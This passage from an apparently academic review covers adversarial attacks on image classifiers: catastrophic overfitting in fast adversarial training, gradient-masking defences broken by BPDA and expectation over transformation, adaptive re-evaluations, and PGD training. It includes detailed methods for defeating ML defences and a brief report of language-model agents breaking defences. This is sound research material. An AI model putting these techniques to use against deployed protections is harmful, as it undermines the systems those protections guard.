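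The perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. So training had degraded the attack itself, and the network had not just memorised what its training examples looked like. Tramèr and colleagues got around this with a white-box attack that takes a small random step before computing its one gradient. This attack was significantly stronger than FGSM at the same radius.

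Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by changing its own loss surface. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attacks were black-box. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only future black-box attackers that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training, so it does not show that the margin grew.

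### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

Single-step training does not always end in the degenerate solution, but when it does, the change is usually sudden. Robustness to multi-step attacks disappears within about one epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even jumps. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this *catastrophic overfitting* in 2020.

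Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, identifies catastrophic overfitting when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%.

Pan tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong. Across three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

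Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. The steep part of the collapse took 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped, which gave a short warning.

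About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these early failures tended to have a smaller logit gap beforehand.

After the collapse, weak iterative attacks also made the network look robust. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD defeated the same network almost completely. An evaluator who switched from FGSM to a short PGD attack could therefore have missed the problem.

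### The loss along the gradient

Gomes compared finished networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under attacks of 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 8/255, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM at 8/255, not collapsed | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM at 16/255, collapsed | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

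The first network looks more than twice as robust as the PGD-trained one under FGSM, but it has no robustness under PGD. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs also reduced its accuracy to 2.0%.

Gomes's test sample was probably about 200 images, so a figure near 30% has a standard error of roughly three points. The small differences between the second and third rows therefore mean little, but chance cannot explain a fall from 73.0% to 0.0%. The second row also shows that single-step training can produce real robustness, at least at this radius, if it does not collapse.

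Gomes also plotted the loss as images move along their gradients. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. In a PGD-trained network, it rises much less, and the decision boundary is further out. In a network with masked gradients, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls rapidly. The second toy network follows this pattern, since its score drops below zero and recovers within a single FGSM step.

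Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same pattern by varying the size of the FGSM step. The accuracy of a collapsed network trained at 8/255 dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for a step of 6/255. True robust accuracy cannot be lower at 2/255 than at 6/255, because every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 6/255. They call the effect *epsilon overfitting*, since the network has fitted particular step sizes and not the whole region.

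### Explanations for the bending

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, attributed the collapse to a decline in local linearity. They measured linearity by *gradient alignment*, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the radius. Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear within that radius.

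In their run on CIFAR-10, alignment dropped sharply around epoch 23, as PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. They also reproduced the collapse without a deep network, using a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the network highly non-linear around the data.

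Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on step length are stronger evidence about the cause than the timing is. Wong, Rice and Kolter had found that starting FGSM from a random point helped, and suggested that it did so by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD examples to change every pixel by exactly 8/255 up or down, as FGSM does. Training on these less varied examples gave 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM.

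A random start shortens the perturbation, because many pixels end up inside the allowed range instead of at its edge. At the recommended setting, the perturbation's average Euclidean length matches that of an FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% with a full step of 8/255. All three runs stopped early, before any collapse could affect the result. The linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

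*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) supports this explanation. Adding noise to the image itself also prevented the collapse, and the paper attributes the benefit to better local linearity rather than to the extra variety in the data.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, add a reason why FGSM is so prone to overstepping. They observed the collapse in training under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its derivative. Suppose the gradient is spread evenly over 1% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and is almost zero elsewhere. The cosine similarity between the FGSM step and the gradient is then √0.01, or 0.1, so most of the step goes toward changing values whose derivatives are almost zero. Their remedy is to adjust the norm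 during training according to how concentrated the gradient is. When they kept the norm fixed, norms close to the maximum norm only delayed the collapse, while norms closer to the Euclidean norm prevented it but gave up some robustness.

Curvature explains why FGSM fails after the collapse, but not why training moves toward a curved solution. One possible explanation involves *abnormal adversarial examples*, for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop in which fitting these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which in turn produces more of them. Suppressing these examples prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments.

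The order of events suggests that abnormal examples do not start the bending, though they may well speed it up once it has begun. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between two gradients that single-step training already computes, one for making the adversarial example and one at the finished example. In the run they show, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the similarity did.

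Other explanations concern what the network learns from FGSM perturbations. In 2022, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported that planting non-robust features in the training data could induce the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare a collapsed network to a backdoored one. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images, and the network learns to return a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class, which the network learns to use as a shortcut to the right label.

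This is possible because FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. That would also explain why, in Gomes's data, the network trained at 16/255 correctly classified 88.5% of images after an FGSM attack of 16/255, but only 71.0% of ordinary images.

To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class. At a perturbation size of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gave a final accuracy under ten-step PGD of 0.00% without the term and 33.99% with it. This fits their theory, but the term could also have helped by keeping the loss smoother. Their plots also show that perturbations from a collapsed network overlap almost completely between classes, which complicates their explanation. They respond that the trigger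 is only a small part of each perturbation.

Their better evidence is that a remedy for the collapse also helps with another problem. They noticed that collapsed networks contain some weights far from their layer's average, and found that penalising these outliers prevents the collapse. They then applied the penalty to "unlearnable" images, which contain added class-specific patterns so that networks learn the patterns instead of the content. With patterns of size 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 10.05% to 86.48%. At 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%, so the parallel has limits.

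Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not push them back. In Pan's run, a second network, made by averaging the weights over recent training steps, kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan moved gradually from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the training loss and robustness along the way. On the paths to collapsed weights, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%.

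Pan's finding that the collapsed weights did not lower the training loss is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' explanation, in which a bent loss surface lowers it. But FGSM accuracy doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which should have meant a much lower loss on FGSM examples. The weights may first drift into the curved region, with most of the improvement coming afterwards. The other explanations are easier to combine. For example, the network could learn a class-specific shortcut as the loss surface bends.

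### Which remedies work

Pan compares twenty fast methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. The results for the existing methods come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The protocol keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a method that eventually collapses can still score well above zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
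| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM (stronger noise, no clipping) | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign (penalty on misaligned gradients) | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-AAER (suppresses abnormal examples) | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

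CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have more classes than CIFAR-10 and are harder. On all three datasets, the best single-step methods nearly match or slightly exceed multi-step training with averaged weights. Since AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, these results are good evidence, though not proof, that the single-step methods moved the decision boundary.

Some remedies are unreliable. With a random start, results on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest safe perturbation for FGSM training only from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255. Suppressing abnormal examples works well on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet its results have a mean of 8.74% and a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so some runs probably collapsed.

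GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to keep the loss locally linear, does well at 8/255. They reported that it also prevents the collapse at larger radii, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, training with it still collapsed in all three runs. The two groups used different training set-ups, and the result may depend on the penalty's weight.

Pan's method combines two penalties on differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images with a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, compared with none of four with it. But the safeguard acted in only one of those four, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Plain FGSM training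 with the reset reached only 38.34%, because the averaged weights lose their robustness too. The high scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet come from the penalties, since the safeguard never acted there.

Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks can also recover after one epoch of training on ordinary images, and adversarial training can then continue. Three runs with this treatment at 16/255 averaged 34.35% accuracy under ten-step PGD, though the researchers warn that the collapse tends to return. Their penalty on outlying weights kept all three runs stable and did slightly better, at 36.21%. Accuracy with the penalty fell to 22.70% under fifty-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack. So a run that avoids the collapse at this radius can still look more than twice as robust under a short attack as under a strong one.

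## The ICLR 2018 defences: shattered, random and vanishing gradients

In single-step adversarial training, the masking develops as the network trains. Many other defences from 2017 and 2018 masked their gradients by design, because they added a component that gradient descent could not work through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for this and measured how common it was among defences at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

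### The nine defences

In a talk about the study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at ICLR 2018. They examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded ensemble adversarial training because it claimed security only against black-box attackers. One of the nine was a borderline case because its inventors said they had not meant it as a defence. It detects adversarial examples by their *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID), a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed.

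Athalye's team tested each defence under the threat model stated in its own paper. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and the defence, but knew only the distribution of any random numbers the defence used. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which came in three types. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next because the defence is random. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long chains of computation. The team defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

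| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Threat model | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | 79% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | Euclidean norm, 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
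| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | inventors' attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | single-step tests only | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | Maximum norm, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | Euclidean norm, 0.005 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
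| Multi-step adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.031 | upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

A radius of 0.031 is about 8/255. The two Euclidean radii use different scalings, so they are not comparable. "Completely" includes the defences left with 5% and 9% accuracy, since random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The figure for activation pruning comes from a later correction.

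### Shattered gradients and a smooth stand-in

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, bit k is 1 if the brightness exceeds k/l, so at ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They aimed to break up the linearity that Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier blamed for adversarial examples. They reported that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

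Between two thresholds of the encoding, a small change in brightness changes no bits, so the derivative is zero. At a threshold, the derivative is undefined. PGD on the pixels therefore has no useful gradient, but an attacker can still change bits by moving a pixel across a threshold. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, this is possible for any pixel within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds. The intervals around the thresholds cover 9 × 0.062, or about 56%, of the brightness range.

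Buckman's team knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work, so they built their own attack on the encoded values. Under this attack, accuracy was still 50% without adversarial training and about 80% with it. Adversarial examples transferred from a different network lowered the accuracy with adversarial training to 67%. The transferred attack was thus stronger than the white-box one, as it had been against the single-step networks, and the 2018 study lists this as one of the warning signs of masking.

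Athalye and colleagues got around the staircase with a technique they called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to get the output, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together in reverse order. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of the problematic step with that of a similar but smooth function. For thermometer encoding, each step becomes a ramp,

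min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 ),

which has a slope of 1 wherever the brightness is above the threshold. The gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the derivatives for all its bits that are currently 1.

Many defences clean the image before classifying it, and for these the stand-in is even simpler. If g is the cleaning step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

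The attacker cleans the image with the defence, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the original. Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real defence. Using the smooth function in both passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

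BPDA reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 1% at a radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The adversarially trained version kept 30% accuracy, but adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Buckman's team had trained the network on examples from their own attack, which was too weak to find the worst perturbations, so the network never learnt to resist them.

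A similar attack defeated the input transformations, which included JPEG compression, cropping, and rebuilding an image from patches of clean images. The attack used BPDA for the non-differentiable steps and averaging for the random ones, and it succeeded for every image and every randomly chosen target class.

Breaking the LID detector required no new technique. Its inventors had tried to evade it by adding its score to the attack's loss, without success. The score depends on an input's nearest neighbours, and these change as the input moves, so the gradient for the current neighbours is a poor guide to how the score will change. Athalye's team ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

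### Random defences and averaged gradients

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placed it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, and a perturbation computed for one often fails on another. Adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced an undefended Inception v3 to 0% accuracy, but its accuracy on the same examples was 96.9% once the random steps were added. Combined with a network from ensemble adversarial training, the defence finished second out of 107 teams in the 2017 competition mentioned earlier.

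They also considered attackers who knew about the random steps. The strongest attack optimised the perturbation against a small, fixed set of patterns, and Inception v3 then correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They did not try an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once, which they called "computationally impossible".

An attacker does not need to go through all the patterns. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed in 2017, optimises the average result over the random patterns. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random draws are enough to estimate it. If t is a pattern drawn from the distribution T,

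∇ₓ E_{t∼T}[ f(t(x)) ] = E_{t∼T}[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws new patterns at every step. Xie's team had kept the same patterns throughout, and their perturbations overfitted to those patterns. With EOT, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

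They also argued that slowing an attack, for example from one second to ten, does not increase robustness. This agrees with the geometric definition, because the margin does not depend on the attacker's running time.

The other random defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some activations to zero at each layer, keeps large ones more often than small ones, and scales up those that remain. Its inventors had tested it only with single gradient steps. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over ten draws and reported 0% accuracy for perturbations of up to 0.031.

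Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon was one of the defence's inventors. Carlini had written the copy and had left out the step that averages the output over many forward passes. To get the accuracy on clean images back up to 83%, he had to prune much less than the inventors had prescribed, which weakened the defence. The 2018 attack mostly failed on the correct version, with a success rate for chosen target classes below 50% even after more than 10,000 steps.

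Perturbations computed on the same network without pruning did better, succeeding 70% of the time. This suggested to Dhillon and Carlini that the pruning was masking the gradient. They then used BPDA, applying the pruning only in the forward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion was therefore right, although the original evidence for it was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini write that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not published their code.

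### Long computations and a change of variables

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator G learns to turn a short random vector z into a realistic image. To classify an image x, the defence first finds the vector whose image is closest to x:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

It does this with a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random starting points, then classifies G(z*) instead of x. Because the generator had learnt only from clean images, G(z*) was expected to look like x without the adversarial noise.

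To differentiate through this search, an attacker has to work back through every descent step, and each one multiplies the gradient by another factor. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 would make it almost 200 million times larger. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of gradient attacks as an advantage of their method.

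When they did run the Carlini–Wagner attack through the whole search, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, it fooled the weakest of their models on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An attacker without a limit can simply replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so the attack should have reached 100%. The low figures are therefore better evidence of an unhelpful gradient than of a robust model.

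Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by changing variables. Instead of adjusting the pixels, their attack adjusts z and considers only images that the generator can produce. It minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the defence found the closest generated image perfectly, it would return G(z) unchanged, since G(z) is already a generated image. The gradient then has to pass through the generator only once.

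This attack found an adversarial example for every image. The mean perturbation, measured as Euclidean distance divided by the number of pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended network. So even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have increased the measured distance by only about 40%.

The real version's search often ends at a slightly different image, which was enough to make these examples fail. A second attack used BPDA, treating the whole search as if it returned its input, and left 55% accuracy. This is the defence that the study counts as partly broken. Athalye's team attributed the remaining accuracy to imperfections in the search. That seems plausible, but 55% is only an upper limit, and their experiments do not show how far a better attack would lower it. PixelDefend cleans images with a different kind of generative model, and the same use of BPDA cut its accuracy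 from 46% to 9%.

### What the successful attacks prove

BPDA, EOT and the change of variables affect only how the attacker searches for a perturbation. The attacker must still submit the finished image to the complete defence, including its staircases and random draws, and keep the perturbation within the original radius. If the defence misclassifies that image, the classifier already had an adversarial example within that radius. The thermometer-encoded network had one within 0.031 of practically every test image when Buckman's team measured 50% accuracy, and its decision boundary was the same when a later attack found them.

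The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The multi-step version, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, in line with their claims. Cascade adversarial training trains one network, attacks it with an iterative method, and then trains a second network on the resulting adversarial examples and new single-step ones. Its robustness was genuine but weak, with a claimed accuracy of 16% at a radius of 0.015, where multi-step adversarial training kept over 70%.

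### Thirteen defences that already had adaptive tests

The lesson for inventors was to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and most did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, reported on every one they selected, and found all thirteen weaker than claimed. They contacted the inventors of every defence, and all but one of the teams replied and confirmed the results.

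The table shows six of the thirteen. All are for CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm radius of about 8/255, except the ensemble, whose radius was 0.01.

| Defence | Problem with the original test | Original accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Used the masked gradients or weak transferred examples | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable loss | 57% | under 5% |
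| Diverse ensemble | Too few steps, and too small | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Gradients not averaged over random draws | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (two versions) | Loss that did not match the attacker's goal | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |

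Some of the mistakes were simple. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% with three attempts per image. On the remaining images, Tramèr's team used an attack that follows the decision boundary, as Boenisch and colleagues later did with private networks. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

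Asymmetrical adversarial training was a much harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to resist their attacks. In one version, a classifier proposes a label and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the proposed label matters, so the attack wasted much of its small perturbation budget on the others. Tramèr's team call a loss like this inconsistent because a higher loss does not always mean a better attack, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. When they instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score, accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%.

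Other defences detected the side effects of particular attacks. The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in a suspicious way. It can detect PGD examples, which tend to have unusually high confidence, and Carlini–Wagner examples, which lie just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the classification. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr's team perturbed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also averaged this objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the examples.

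A defence called Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy trains the network with a different loss, after which the largest logit is near 0 and the others are near −200. This reminded the team of an old problem with defensive distillation. They tried dividing the logits by a constant, which breaks distillation, but this only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding which of several fixed points is closest to the image's internal representation, so the team attacked that distance directly and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

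Tramèr and colleagues measured how large a perturbation an attack needed against two of the thirteen defences. Neither defence had moved the decision boundary much, if at all. The first filters images to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Fooling it on MNIST took a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The second detects adversarial audio by checking whether a speech recogniser transcribes part of a recording the same way on its own as within the whole recording. This defence raised the median perturbation from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

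A few of the defences may have moved the decision boundary somewhat. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When Tramèr's team removed this step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never seen an adversarial example in training. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made it slightly robust. The team argued that the original tests had not supported the claims made for the thirteen defences, but did not claim that the ideas behind them were worthless.

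Combining a defence with adversarial training often left the network less robust than adversarial training alone, as it had with thermometer encoding. The adversarially trained ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. With k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, accuracy fell almost to zero. A component that makes damaging examples hard for an outside attacker to find can also make them hard for the training attack to find, so the network trains on few of them.

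Tramèr and colleagues warned against turning their attacks into a standard test, arguing that someone can build a fragile defence to stop any given attack. They also concluded that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence. AutoAttack had covered four of the same thirteen defences, but only partly broke two that their attacks broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

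*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could break defences themselves. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of real ones from research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences. Newer models would probably do better, but these early 2025 results already show that some adaptive attacks can be automated. Defenders are still behind, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

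## Multi-step adversarial training: a defence that moves the boundary

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replaced the single FGSM step in adversarial training with several steps of PGD. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked this defence in 2018, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while most of the other defences they tested fell to almost nothing. Other researchers have since measured the distance from the images to the decision boundary in networks trained this way, which is better evidence of a larger margin than accuracy at one radius.

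### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead lower the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example those that change no pixel by more than 8/255. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the trainer solves the outer one by choosing weights that minimise this worst-case loss. With the usual log loss, if an image's worst-case loss is below log 2, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation. A network could not truly minimise this objective by masking its gradients, because the maximum covers all allowed perturbations, not just those an attack finds.

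Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Move each image in the batch to a random point within 8 brightness steps of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move every pixel by 2 brightness steps along its sign, and bring any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge. Do this seven times.
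3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the last step as a formula, for a batch of N images and a learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This update treats the perturbations δᵢ as constants, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues note that the theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because common network components aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

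For example, such a step moves the boundary of the linear classifier with one strong feature and 100 weak ones. With a budget of 0.2, the worst perturbation lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 and each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so the score drops from 3 to −1.2. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature in the training example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strong feature's weight therefore rises from 1 to about 1.06, while each weak feature's weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.192 because the feature's value is now negative. The margin grows from 0.143 to 0.147. A step on the unperturbed example would have raised all 101 weights.

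### Attacks on the trained networks

The method depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum of the loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though isolated, more damaging perturbations could still exist. If they are right, a network trained against PGD should resist all gradient-only attacks, but the experiments only support this conjecture and don't prove it.

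Their results for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 were:

| Attack | Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | The network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
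| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

This pattern is the opposite of what masking produces. Attacks on the network itself do more damage than attacks transferred from another network. Nearly tripling the number of steps lowers accuracy by only 4.2 points, whereas the collapsed single-step networks lost all their accuracy when the attack went from one step to many.

Robustness also required a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some became the trivial classifier with an infinite margin, giving every image the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Wider networks had a lower loss under attack. The robust network was still less accurate on unperturbed images than the same architecture with ordinary training, which reached 95.2%.

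### How far the boundary moved

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples of Euclidean size 0.5. They picked 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they used an optimiser with no fixed budget to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They then searched for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions per image.

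The published table gives the results as accuracies, which the researchers scaled by each network's accuracy on ordinary images. At a distance of 0.25, for example, the figures are 1.91% and 79.93%. Dividing out the scaling gives the number of images, out of 100, whose nearest known boundary point lies beyond each distance:

| Euclidean distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
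| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
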